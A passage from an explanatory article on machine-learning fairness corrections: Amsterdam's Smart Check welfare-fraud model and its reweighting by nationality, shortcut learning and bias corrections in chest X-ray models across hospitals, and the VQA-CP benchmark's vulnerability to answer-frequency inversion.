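Neither theorem implies that narrowing one gap must widen another. Lighthouse Reports goes too far when it writes that, with unequal base rates, reducing the gap in false positive rates will "invariably" increase the gap in false discovery rates or in the share flagged. The city's figures provide a counterexample. Suppose it had cancelled a random one in four flags on non-Dutch applicants. The share flagged would fall from 53.0% to 39.8%, much closer to the 34.6% for Dutch applicants. The false positive rate would fall from 43.9% to 32.9%,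 and the false negative rate would rise from 40.8% to 55.6%, the same as for Dutch applicants. The false discovery rate would stay at 33.3%, so that gap would not change. This would be a bad policy, because it would find fewer errors and treat people differently by nationality, but it would narrow several gaps and widen none of those in the table. The false positive rates would still be unequal, and under the theorem, the city could not close every gap.

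The city gave priority to the gap in the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This share is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate, since it requires labels only for the people the model flagged. But it can hide a difference between groups in how likely people who did nothing wrong are to be flagged. If 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants needed investigation, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of each group, a Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would have a 28% chance of being flagged and a non-Dutch one a 37% chance.

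The appropriate fairness measure depends on the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates for decisions about detention. Smart Check falls between these cases because a flag led only to a second look, but that look could itself be distressing.

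### Reweighting by nationality and label

To reduce the gap, the city changed how much each training case counted. Among cases worth investigating, it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less. Among the other cases, it did the opposite. A common method by Kamiran and Calders produces this pattern. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give its formula:

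weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

The top of the fraction is how common a combination of group and label would be if the two were unrelated, and the bottom is how common it actually is. Here is an invented training set of 1,000 cases:

| Group and label | Actual cases | Cases if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 360 | 400 | 1.11 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 440 | 400 | 0.91 |
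| Non-Western, worth investigating | 140 | 100 | 0.71 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 60 | 100 | 1.67 |

Before weighting, 45% of the Western cases and 70% of the non-Western cases are worth investigating. After weighting, both figures are 50%, so nationality no longer predicts the label.

Importance weighting is meant to make the data match the population in which people will use the model. These weights instead make nationality and label unrelated in the data, whether or not they are unrelated in any real population. The weighted data may be closer to the truth if the recorded difference came entirely from prejudiced investigations, but if the difference was real, the weights add a deliberate error.

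Ionescu and colleagues show that when a logistic regression includes nationality as an input, reweighting shifts every score in a group by the same amount on the log-odds scale. That amount is the log odds of the overall rate minus the log odds of the group's rate. In the example, non-Western applicants move down by 0.85 and Western applicants move up by 0.20. The Western shift is smaller because the overall rate is closer to the larger group's rate. A non-Western applicant's score would fall from 0.60 to 0.39, and a Western applicant's would rise from 0.55 to 0.60. With a threshold of 0.56, investigators would now see the Western applicant instead of the non-Western one.

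Smart Check did not have nationality as an input, so the weights could work only through features that differed between nationalities. They would also change the scores of other people who shared those features. Ionescu and colleagues caution that the effect of reweighting may be less predictable in models without such an input.

Their simulations show how the correction can harm a minority group when a flag brings a benefit, such as medical care. In one setting, 13.5% of the minority and 10% of the majority had a condition. Reweighting raised the share of the minority's cases that the model missed from 30.7% to 36.8%. It also narrowed the gap in missed cases between the groups, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more of the minority's cases. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed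 the harm. In a welfare check, where a flag is a burden, the correction harms the group whose scores go up.

*FairBalance* (2021) proposes weights meant to equalize error rates directly. Each case's weight is the size of its group divided by the number of cases in that group with the same label, so both labels carry equal total weight within the group. In the example, half of all the cases are worth investigating, so these weights are exactly twice those in the table and the same model fits best. Amsterdam's training data were also fairly close to half and half, so they might have made little difference there.

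The correction worked on the pre-pilot data. The model now wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In the city's internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, a bias the city had not checked for, and that gap grew too.

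### The live pilot

The city listed Smart Check in the public Algorithm Register before the pilot. The entry, titled *Researchworthiness*, still describes the model as treating groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics. In 2023, the model scored nearly 1,600 incoming applications, from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports or from April to July according to the register. One employee checked each flagged application before a second began a full investigation, and a third made the final decision.

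This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The number of investigations mostly rose, although the city had built the model to reduce it. Investigations that the model prompted were about as likely to find a problem as those that caseworkers had started.

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The project's manager had wanted perhaps another 12 months to test and improve the model. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Caseworkers went back to doing the screening. According to the city's analysis, their mistakes also fell more often on women and Dutch nationals.

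### What could have caused the reversal

The threshold probably explains the extra investigations. Suppose that half the training cases but only 7% of real applications were worth investigating, and that the two sets did not otherwise differ. An applicant who scored 0.56 would then have had about a 9% chance of needing investigation. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low, because there were many more wrong flags than missed cases.

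A lower base rate does not as easily explain why the bias changed direction. In the earlier example, the model wrongly flags 15% of each group, with false positive rates of 28% for Dutch and 37% for non-Dutch applicants. If those rates stayed the same but only 7% of each group needed investigation, the model would wrongly flag 26% of Dutch and 35% of non-Dutch applicants, which would bring back the original bias. But the false positive rates might also have changed. The published totals cover a single threshold, so they cannot show how large the gap would have been at another.

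The applicants may also have changed. The pilot came more than a year after the last pre-pilot applications, and the city had fitted its weights to older investigations. If nationality was less closely related to the new applicants' features or errors, the same correction could have been too strong. Ionescu and colleagues found a similar overcorrection in their simulations. One decision tree had almost no gap in missed cases between groups, and reweighting created a gap of 4.3 percentage points in the opposite direction.

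openresearch.amsterdam's *Analyzing Bias in Machine Learning* describes how differences between old and new cases affected another model's bias test. When the analysts mixed old and new cases instead of separating them by date, their average measure of disparity in false positives fell from 0.40 to 0.16, although the model's overall performance stayed the same.

Or the investigators may have changed how they judged applications. A "wrong" flag is one that an investigator disagreed with. In the pre-pilot this judgement had no consequences, but in the pilot it affected whether someone got their benefits. If investigators became quicker to clear Dutch applicants and women, the model would seem more biased against them even if its flags had not changed. Investigators had also cleared these two groups more often when caseworkers did the flagging, which is weak evidence for this explanation.

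Finally, some of the reversal could be chance. Suppose the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 120 men (15%) and 146 women (18.3%). Women would then be 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, as they were in the pilot. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from −0.4 to 6.9 percentage points, so there might be no real difference. If the model had wrongly flagged 30% of the men and the ratio were the same, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

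Lighthouse Reports published counts of right and wrong predictions, broken down by eight characteristics, for both versions of the model on the training, pre-pilot and pilot data. An analyst can use the number of people in each category to test whether a difference between groups could be due to chance, and can also compare the two versions on the pilot data. If the original model was biased against Dutch applicants there too, something other than the reweighting must have changed. This comparison is imperfect because investigators had less reason to examine people whom only the original model would have flagged. The city also could not reproduce its original split into training and test data, and some figures for the reweighted model differ from those in the city's bias report.

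The totals cannot show whether the applicants or the labelling changed, because either change would alter the same counts. To find out, the city could have asked one team to judge a random sample of applications from both periods, without telling the team which ones the model had flagged. The totals also cover only one characteristic at a time. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned before the pilot that reweighting by nationality might leave migrant women worse off, but totals for nationality and gender separately cannot show whether it did.

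## Chest X-rays: fairness corrections that held in one hospital

Amsterdam tested its correction on nearly 1,600 applications, and the published totals do not show why the bias changed direction. Chest X-rays allow a much larger test because several hospitals have released large collections of images with diagnoses. Researchers can correct thousands of models for bias using one hospital's images, then measure how much each model's performance differs between patient groups at other hospitals.

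### Hospitals and markers as shortcuts

Researchers already knew that X-ray models often rely on shortcuts. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on images from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two places but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

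The score was high partly because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of images had the pneumonia label, than at the NIH, where 1.2% did. If we pair each ill patient with each healthy one, about three-quarters of the pairs have an ill patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from the NIH. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai patient as riskier therefore had an AUC of 0.861. A network could easily learn this rule. Zech and colleagues trained one to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of images from each, helped by the metal markers that technicians use to show left and right. Within each hospital, where this shortcut is useless, the pneumonia model's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

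Zech and colleagues then varied the shortcut by choosing which patients to train on. When 5% of the training patients from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 at those two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% for Mount Sinai and 0.1% for the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

Early COVID-19 models had an extreme version of this problem. Developers often took all their positive images from one collection and all their negative images from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models this way and found that they lost half their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. Giving an image the style of side marker common in the positive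 collection, or moving the patient's collarbones to the top edge, raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

Testing a model at another hospital does not catch every shortcut. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a model that recognises sex will predict the disease more accurately at both. DeGrave and colleagues therefore recommend examining which parts of an image a model relies on, as well as testing it on external data.

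### Age, sex and race as shortcuts

Neural networks can also recognise a patient's age, sex and self-reported race from a chest X-ray, although radiologists cannot recognise race this way. Suppose a disease is three times as common in old patients as in young ones. A model that recognises age can improve its average accuracy by raising every old patient's predicted risk and lowering every young patient's. A young patient with faint signs of the disease may then fall below the threshold for a positive prediction, while an old patient with the same signs stays above it.

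In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in models trained on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 357,167 images from a Boston hospital. Each model predicted one of four labels: an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), fluid around the lungs (effusion), a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) or "no finding". They focused on the error that leaves an ill patient untreated. This is a false negative for the three diseases but a false positive for "no finding", because the model has labelled an ill person as healthy.

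Ordinary training produced gaps of up to 30 percentage points between patients aged 80 to 100 and those aged 18 to 40. It also produced gaps by sex, by race, and between Black women and white men.

To measure how much demographic information a model contained, Yang and colleagues took its features, the numbers it calculates from an image just before making a prediction. They kept these fixed and trained a logistic regression to predict the patient's group from them. Models tended to have larger gaps when the group could be predicted more accurately from their features, with a correlation of 0.82 for "no finding" by age and 0.59 for pneumothorax by sex. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove the models used the information, since features can contain information that doesn't affect the prediction.

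### Training on the worst-served group

One family of corrections changes how much each group counts in training. The simplest version, resampling, shows the model images from under-represented groups more often. GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, sets the weights according to the model's errors. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define its goal as minimising

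max over groups g of L(g)

where L(g) is the average loss in group g. Suppose 900 patients are old and 100 are young, and training can reach either of two models. The first has a loss of 0.2 for the old and 1.0 for the young, and the second has 0.3 and 0.4. Ordinary training prefers the first, because its average loss is 0.28 and the second's is 0.31. GroupDRO prefers the second, because its worst group has a loss of 0.4 instead of 1.0. In practice, the algorithm raises the weight of any group with a high loss after each small batch of images, then adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss. It needs to know each patient's group during training but not afterwards.

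GroupDRO offers some protection if a new hospital has a different mix of patients, provided the loss L(g) within each group g stays the same. If a share q(g) of the hospital's patients belongs to group g, the average loss there is Σ q(g) · L(g), which cannot exceed the largest L(g). But if the new hospital's scanner makes young patients' images harder to read, L(young) rises, and nothing in the training limits how far.

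GroupDRO also has difficulty with large networks, because they can memorise their training images. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, which leaves GroupDRO little to improve. Sagawa and colleagues saw this in a model that judged whether celebrities had blond or dark hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men. With standard settings, accuracy on new photographs from the worst group was 41.1%, with or without GroupDRO. With a strong penalty that stopped the network from memorising, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% with GroupDRO and 37.8% with ordinary training. Average accuracy was 93.5% with GroupDRO and 95.8% without it.

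### Removing group information from the features

The other family tries to remove the demographic information itself. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, designed the best-known method, DANN, for models that have to work on a new source of data, such as reviews of a different type of product. Yang and colleagues used demographic groups in place of data sources. Training then works as follows:

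1. A feature extractor turns each X-ray into a list of numbers.
2. One network predicts the disease from these numbers, and a second network predicts the patient's group.
3. The second network adjusts itself to predict the group more accurately.
4. The feature extractor adjusts itself to help the first network and hinder the second. It does this by reversing the sign of the correction that the second network sends back.

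The extractor therefore minimises

disease loss − λ × group loss

where λ sets how strongly the developer wants to remove group information. If training succeeds, the second network can do little better than guess. After training, the developer discards it.

This goal can conflict with detecting the disease. Suppose half the patients are old and half are young, and 30% of the old and 10% of the young are ill. An ill patient then has a 75% chance of being old, so features that detect the illness perfectly also reveal something about age. The extractor would have to discard some of the evidence of illness to hide age completely. A variant called CDANN reduces the conflict by hiding the group only among patients with the same diagnosis.

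In the COVID-19 collections, all the positive images came from one source, so removing information about the source from the features would also have removed information about the disease. DeGrave and colleagues point out that methods like DANN therefore can't be used to remove the source shortcut.

### From Boston to other hospitals

Yang and colleagues compared six training methods: ordinary training, resampling, GroupDRO, DANN, CDANN and a general technique that averages a model's weights over the course of training. They applied each method to four labels and four ways of grouping patients (by age, sex, race, and sex and race together). For each combination, they used 12 settings and three random starts, training 3,456 models in total on the Boston images.

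The corrections worked well on new images from Boston. For cardiomegaly, the false negative rates of ordinary models differed by about 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest adults. Some models trained with GroupDRO or DANN closed this gap and kept a similar AUC. But for "no finding", models with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have lower average precision and larger gaps in how well their predicted risks matched reality. The same conflict between fairness measures arose in Amsterdam.

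Yang and colleagues combined five collections of external data, from Stanford, the NIH, Spain, Vietnam and a pneumothorax competition. Models with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC on these images, but their fairness was much harder to predict from the Boston results. For each of the 16 combinations of label and grouping, they calculated the correlation across models between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere. A correlation near 1 would mean that a hospital could pick the model that was fairest in Boston and expect it to be among the fairest elsewhere.

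The correlation was negative in five combinations, positive but below 0.5 in three, and 0.5 or higher in the other eight. For effusion by age it was 0.98, so differences between models in Boston accounted for about 96% of the variation elsewhere. For pneumothorax by sex and race it was −0.50. The models that looked fairest in Boston tended to be among the less fair on external data, so choosing by the Boston gap would have been worse than choosing at random.

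So a correction that holds in one hospital sometimes holds in others, but the Boston results alone could not show when it would. Only the Boston and Stanford datasets record race, so the external results for pneumothorax by sex and race come from Stanford alone, where just 2.6% of the images are of Black women.

Merging the external collections also makes the results by age harder to interpret. The NIH collection contributed about 31,000 images of people aged 18 to 40 but only about 1,000 of people over 80, while the Spanish collection contributed about 13,000 of the younger group and 33,000 of the older. If a model reads Spanish images less well than NIH images, it will seem to do worse on old people, even if age makes no difference within either collection. Some of the measured gaps between age groups may therefore be partly due to differences between hospitals.

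### Where the new gap comes from

Yang and colleagues also split the gap at a new hospital into parts. If E(women, home) is the error rate for women at the original hospital, and the other terms follow the same pattern, then

gap elsewhere = gap at home + (rise in women's error rate) − (rise in men's error rate)

where each gap is the women's rate minus the men's. This is an identity, so it holds for any model and any pair of hospitals. A model can be perfectly fair at home and unfair elsewhere if the move harms one group more than the other.

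One example is a model trained in the usual way on the Stanford images to predict "no finding", so a false positive is an illness the model missed. At Stanford, the false positive rates for women and men differed by only 0.1 percentage points. On the Boston images, the rate was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, which produced a gap of 3.2 points (3.0 if calculated from the rounded figures).

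Correcting the Stanford model for fairness at Stanford could hardly have helped, because there was almost no gap to close. The decomposition points to a change for women between the two hospitals, but it cannot identify the cause. One possible cause is the "no finding" label, which applied to 39.8% of images in Boston and 10.0% at Stanford. This difference suggests that the patients or the labelling practices were very different. The hospital also needs diagnoses and group membership for its own patients to calculate the parts of the decomposition. With those data it could measure the gap directly, but the decomposition also shows which group to investigate.

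### Choosing a model before seeing the new hospital's data

A developer usually has to choose a model before knowing where hospitals will use it. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for making this choice from Boston data alone. They first excluded models whose AUC in Boston was much below that of the best ordinary model. For each rule, they then measured how much the chosen model's gap exceeded that of the fairest available model, which they identified from the external data. This time they kept the five external collections separate, which gave 42 combinations of dataset, label and grouping.

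Choosing the model whose features revealed the least about the patient's group led, on average, to smaller fairness gaps elsewhere than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, DANN had the smallest average gap outside Boston.

This is probably because a model can achieve a small fairness gap at the hospital where it was trained in two ways. It may ignore age, or it may use age in ways that happen to balance out among that hospital's patients. The balance can fail when the patients or scanners change, and a model that encodes little information about age depends on it less. This explanation fits the results, but the study did not test it directly.

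The advantage also seems modest. Trafton's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, an MIT News article about the research, describes the models corrected by methods like DANN as only "slightly" fairer on new patients than those corrected by methods like GroupDRO. The paper reports p-values as small as 1.86 × 10⁻¹¹⁷ for its comparisons, but these overstate the evidence because the tests compared 1,000 resampled averages for each option, and more resampling would have made the p-values smaller without any new data. The underlying evidence is 42 overlapping comparisons from five collections, and only eight of those comparisons involve race.

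Removing demographic information is also not always desirable. Sex affects the risk of some diseases, such as breast cancer, so a model that could not use it might make worse predictions for everyone. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model should rely on such a characteristic to the degree that it truly affects the disease.

Another way to reduce demographic information is to distort the training images. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) rotated, stretched and shrank chest X-rays and applied a fisheye effect. Models trained on these images were worse at recognising demographic groups, and differences in error rates fell by about 5% between racial groups, 14% between age groups and 22% between the sexes. Developers can use the method without knowing anyone's race, age or sex, but most of each difference remained.

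### Testing and training locally

In Trafton's article, Haoran Zhang, a lead author of the Boston study, advises hospitals to test any outside model on their own patients and to train their own models when they have enough data.

Local testing is the more reliable safeguard, because it measures the gap between groups at the hospital itself instead of predicting it from another hospital's data. But it takes many images. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 100 patients with a collapsed lung in each of two groups, and the model misses 20% in one and 25% in the other. The 95% confidence interval for this five-point difference extends about 12 points either way, so the hospital cannot tell which group has the higher miss rate. In Boston, 3.4% of images showed a collapsed lung. At that rate, finding 100 cases per group would require about 2,900 images from each. With 1,000 cases per group, the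 interval would still extend nearly four points either way.

A small hospital may therefore need to combine its results with those of similar hospitals, or keep measuring for years. Until it has enough cases, a model with little demographic information in its features is a reasonable choice. The hospital may have to ask the developer to measure how much the features contain, since buyers often cannot inspect a commercial model's features.

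When the Boston study appeared, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not require developers to test clinical AI on external data, as Yang and colleagues noted. By May 2024 the agency had approved 882 AI-enabled devices, 671 of them for radiology.

The case for local training is strongest where the training data for imported models included no patients like the local ones. In *The Case for Local AI Development*, Terespolsky, Yassi and colleagues (2026) studied former gold miners in southern Africa, many of whom have tuberculosis, silicosis (scarring from silica dust) or both. The two diseases can look alike on an X-ray. Existing systems had AUCs above 0.90 at distinguishing tuberculosis from normal lungs, but the best one reached only 0.81 when the sample also included silicosis. Terespolsky and colleagues then mapped how a publicly available model grouped about 2,000 of the miners'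 images. The model separated healthy people from tuberculosis patients in an international dataset, but it put nearly all the miners in one cluster, whether or not they had tuberculosis.

A common remedy is to continue training such a model on a small local dataset. Terespolsky and colleagues warn that the original biases often survive this, and that a small dataset may contain too few examples of overlapping diseases. They want public institutions to collect representative images and develop models locally.

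Even a model trained and used in one hospital can learn shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues trained a network to distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, and it made no errors on the test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%), so the department was a useful clue to the diagnosis. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with their colours inverted. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images. A hospital that trains its own model should therefore test it separately by department and scanner, as well as by demographic group.

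### Foundation models, synthetic images and dataset audits

Newer models can learn from X-rays without disease labels, by matching each image to the radiologist's report. This avoids some labelling errors but does not remove demographic information. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested one such model, CheXzero, against three radiologists on 666 Stanford images. CheXzero detected disease about as well as the radiologists did but had larger gaps between demographic groups. On a Spanish collection, its rate of missed cases differed by more than five percentage points between the sexes for 31 of 48 findings, and by more than 20 points between the oldest and youngest adults for 45. The comparison with radiologists by race is less certain, because only about 36 of the 666 images show Black patients if they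 have the same mix as the full Stanford dataset.

Synthetic images can fill in groups that real data lack. Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, adapted an image generator to produce X-rays from descriptions of patients, such as a 62-year-old white man with an enlarged heart. As they increased the synthetic share of the training data from none to all, their measure of differences in AUC between racial groups fell from 0.062 to 0.010, and the same measure for age groups fell from 0.058 to 0.008. Overall AUC rose from 0.911 to 0.932.

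These are large improvements, but groups with similar AUCs can still have different error rates at the threshold a hospital uses. The study measured error-rate gaps separately and found 0.037 for race and 0.042 for age. Rehman and colleagues do not report group gaps separately for a hospital whose images were not used in training. The generator was trained on Stanford images, so it may reproduce features of Stanford's scanners and patients. Given the Boston results, a correction of this kind needs to be tested for group gaps on an outside hospital's images before any hospital relies on it.

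Other researchers look for shortcuts in a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each test for one type of shortcut. The tests showed that image sharpness and contrast could reveal the diagnosis in COVIDx, a popular COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Finding no shortcut rules out only the types tested. DeGrave and colleagues took the positive images for a second dataset from BIMCV, one of those three collections, and models trained on that dataset did badly elsewhere.

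In *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (August 2026), The Jerusalem Post describes G-AUDIT, a more general tool developed by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA. It examines an attribute's utility, meaning how much it helps to predict the label, and its detectability, meaning how easily a model can recognise it in the data. In Zech and colleagues' pneumonia data, the hospital would have scored high on both. In a set of skin images, G-AUDIT rated image height, image width and year of collection as the greatest risks. In a set of health records, it rated the doctor's specialty as a greater risk than the patient's sex or race for several tasks.

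This suggests that developers who check only demographic groups may miss the strongest shortcuts. But the tool can assess only the attributes that analysts give it. At Mount Sinai, it could have flagged the emergency department's inverted images only if someone had recorded the department, scanner or colour scheme and included it in the audit.

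## Questions about images and text: corrections fitted to one benchmark

Shortcuts in X-ray collections come from scanners, markers and patients, but shortcuts can also come from the wording of a dataset written by paid workers. In the late 2010s, researchers found that models could answer many questions about photographs without using the photograph, and could often judge how two sentences relate after reading only one of them. Researchers built a test to detect when models answered image questions this way, then published a series of corrections with increasingly high scores on it. Much of the improvement came from a quirk in how the test was built.

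### Clues in the wording

A model for visual question answering receives a photograph and a question about it, and usually picks an answer from a list of a thousand or more. People tend to ask about things they can see, so in early datasets the correct answer to most questions of the form "Is there a ...?" was "yes". VQA v2, which became the most popular dataset, pairs each question with two photographs for which the answers differ. This made "yes" and "no" about equally common, but many other answers remained easy to guess. If a question mentions grass, for example, the answer is often "green".

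Text inference has a similar problem. The model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. To build SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs, workers read a photo caption and wrote a new sentence for each of the three labels. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) explains that workers could save effort by adding "no" or "never" to make a contradiction, or by adding a reason with "because" to make a sentence that the caption neither implies nor contradicts. A model that reads only the second sentence, called the hypothesis, gets 67.0% of SNLI's labels right. Always choosing the most common label gets 34.3% right, according to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2019).

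Testing on held-out pairs from SNLI rewards this shortcut, because the same workers wrote them.

### A test that reverses the common answers

VQA-CP, where CP stands for "changing priors", contains the questions from VQA v2 divided into new training and test sets. According to *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020), the questions were first sorted into 65 types by their opening words. Questions of the same type with the same answer were then grouped together, and each group was assigned at random to training or testing. As a result, answers that are common for a type of question in training tend to be rare in the test, and vice versa, so a model that relies on the most common training answers for each type should do badly.

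This is selection by outcome, which the creators introduced on purpose. It would not harm a model that interpreted every photograph perfectly, because the photograph determines the answer. But a model that cannot determine the answer with certainty from the photograph has to rely on how common each answer is, and the frequencies in the training data are wrong.

### Training against a question-only model

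The usual correction starts by training a second model on the question alone. Without the photograph, this model can learn only the patterns in the wording. The main model then trains with its help, and He and colleagues give a clear version of how this works, which they developed for text inference. During training, the two models' probabilities are multiplied:

combined probability of an answer ∝ (bias model's probability) × (main model's probability)

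The sign ∝ means the products are rescaled to add up to 1. Training adjusts only the main model, to make the combined prediction as accurate as possible. After training, developers discard the bias model and use the main model alone.

Suppose 90% of the training questions that begin "Is there a" have the answer "yes". The bias model gives "yes" a probability of 90%. If the main model gives it 50%, the combined prediction is also 90%. When the answer is "yes", the loss is already small and the main model has little to learn. When the answer is "no", the combined prediction gives "no" only 10%, so the loss is large and the main model has to find something in the photograph that explains the exception. If the photograph contains no useful evidence, the main model does best by staying at 50%.

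Other versions penalise the main model more directly, and these can overshoot. Teney and colleagues built a simple one. It adds a copy of each training question with a random photograph, and penalises the model for giving the recorded answer a high probability, because the random photograph does not support that answer. In the example, the average penalty is

0.9 × P(yes) + 0.1 × P(no)

This penalty is lowest when the model always answers "no". A strong enough penalty therefore trains the model to favor whichever answer was rare in training, which is usually the right answer on the VQA-CP test.

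### Random guesses that beat published methods

Teney and colleagues tried some deliberately useless methods to find out how much a method could gain from the test's construction alone. One guessed at random, choosing each answer as often as it appeared for that type of question in training. Another inverted those frequencies. If 90% of the training answers were "yes", the inverted frequencies would be in the ratio 1/0.9 to 1/0.1, so the method would guess "no" 90% of the time. If 90% of the test answers were "no", it would be right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time without reading the rest of the question or looking at the photograph.

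The second column of the table gives accuracy on 8,000 questions that Teney and colleagues held out from the VQA-CP training data, and the other columns give accuracy on the VQA-CP test set.

| Method | Held-out training data | Test: all | Test: yes/no | Test: numbers | Test: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses, training frequencies | 37.62% | 10.44% | 25.87% | 9.27% | 2.57% |
| Random guesses, inverted frequencies | 24.35% | 31.81% | 83.25% | 49.30% | 0.02% |
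| Standard model | 64.73% | 38.82% | 42.98% | 12.18% | 43.95% |
| Standard model, top answer hidden | 30.90% | 40.61% | 82.44% | 27.63% | 22.26% |
| Random-photograph penalty, weight 5 | 59.28% | 51.15% | 75.06% | 24.30% | 45.99% |
| Random-photograph penalty, weight 12 | 54.24% | 55.37% | 83.89% | 41.60% | 44.20% |

The inverted guesses scored 83.25% on yes/no questions, while the best published method in the comparison scored 72.78%. They also beat every published method on questions answered with a number. They did poorly only on the "other" questions, which have too many possible answers for guessing to work.

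Hiding the top answer was almost as effective on yes/no questions. Teney and colleagues took a standard model and, at test time, gave its highest-scoring answer the lowest possible score, so that it returned its second-ranked answer instead. Its yes/no accuracy rose from 42.98% to 82.44%, although the model had not become any better at interpreting photographs. The two figures can add up to more than 100% because the benchmark may credit both answers when annotators disagreed, and because the researchers reported each method at the stage of training where it did best. On the held-out training data, overall accuracy fell from 64.73% to 30.90%.

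Most researchers had missed such losses because they checked performance on ordinary questions by training and testing a new copy of the model on VQA v2. "Yes" and "no" are about equally common in that dataset, so a method that favours rare answers has little imbalance to reverse. With a penalty weight of 12, the retrained model's accuracy was only 2.7 points below the standard model's. The copy trained on VQA-CP lost 10.5 points on held-out training data.

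### Choosing settings on the test set

VQA-CP has no official validation set, the separate data developers normally use to choose a model's settings. Almost all the published methods were tuned on the test set instead, which hides how hard it is to choose a model without data from where it will be used.

A method can exploit the inverted answers this way even if its designer didn't intend it to. Suppose a developer tries several penalty weights and keeps the one with the best overall test score, which in the table means choosing 12 over 5. This adds 8.8 points on yes/no questions and 17.3 on number questions, but reduces accuracy on the harder "other" questions and on held-out training data. Using the test score to decide when to stop training causes the same problem. Because random guesses can beat a trained model on this test, Teney and colleagues note that a model might score best early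 in training, or even before it.

The researchers see a sign of real progress at the lower weight, which raised the score on "other" questions by 2.0 points. This is weak evidence, because the same model lost 2.3 points on held-out "other" questions, and the researchers chose the weight by its score on the "other" test questions. They recommend testing one trained model on both kinds of data and focusing on the "other" questions.

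A correction can also be genuine but narrow. One aimed at the opening words "what color" does not stop a model from answering "yellow" whenever the question mentions a banana. For *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, Si, Meng and colleagues (2022) built nine tests from VQA v2, each aimed at a different clue or combination of clues, such as the opening words, a keyword or an object in the photograph. Each test contains questions whose answers are rare given that clue. They left the training data in their natural proportions, so inverting the frequencies should help less. One of the best methods on VQA-CP improved its base model on only a few of the nine tests.

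### Mixed results in text inference

In text inference too, a correction works best when its designer knows which shortcut the test targets. He and colleagues tried several bias models on a test where the second sentence reuses words from the first without following from it, as in "The senator near the lawyer danced" and "The lawyer danced". They scored each model on such pairs by F1, which combines the share of the pairs it finds with the share of its reports that are correct. An uncorrected language model scored 0.4 out of 100. Its score rose to 23.7 with a bias model that read only the second sentence, and to 41.2 with one that used features designed to capture shared words.

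Even a well-chosen bias model needs some counterexamples in the training data. In another experiment, He and colleagues added a word naming the label to some of the training pairs. When 90% of pairs had this clue, ordinary models lost about 20 points on a test where the word was random, while the corrected ones lost at most about 5. When every pair had the clue, all the models guessed at random on the test, because nothing in the data distinguished the clue from the meaning.

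Zhang and colleagues used importance weighting in their 2019 study. If y is the label and h is the second sentence, each training pair gets the weight

w = 1 / P(y | h)

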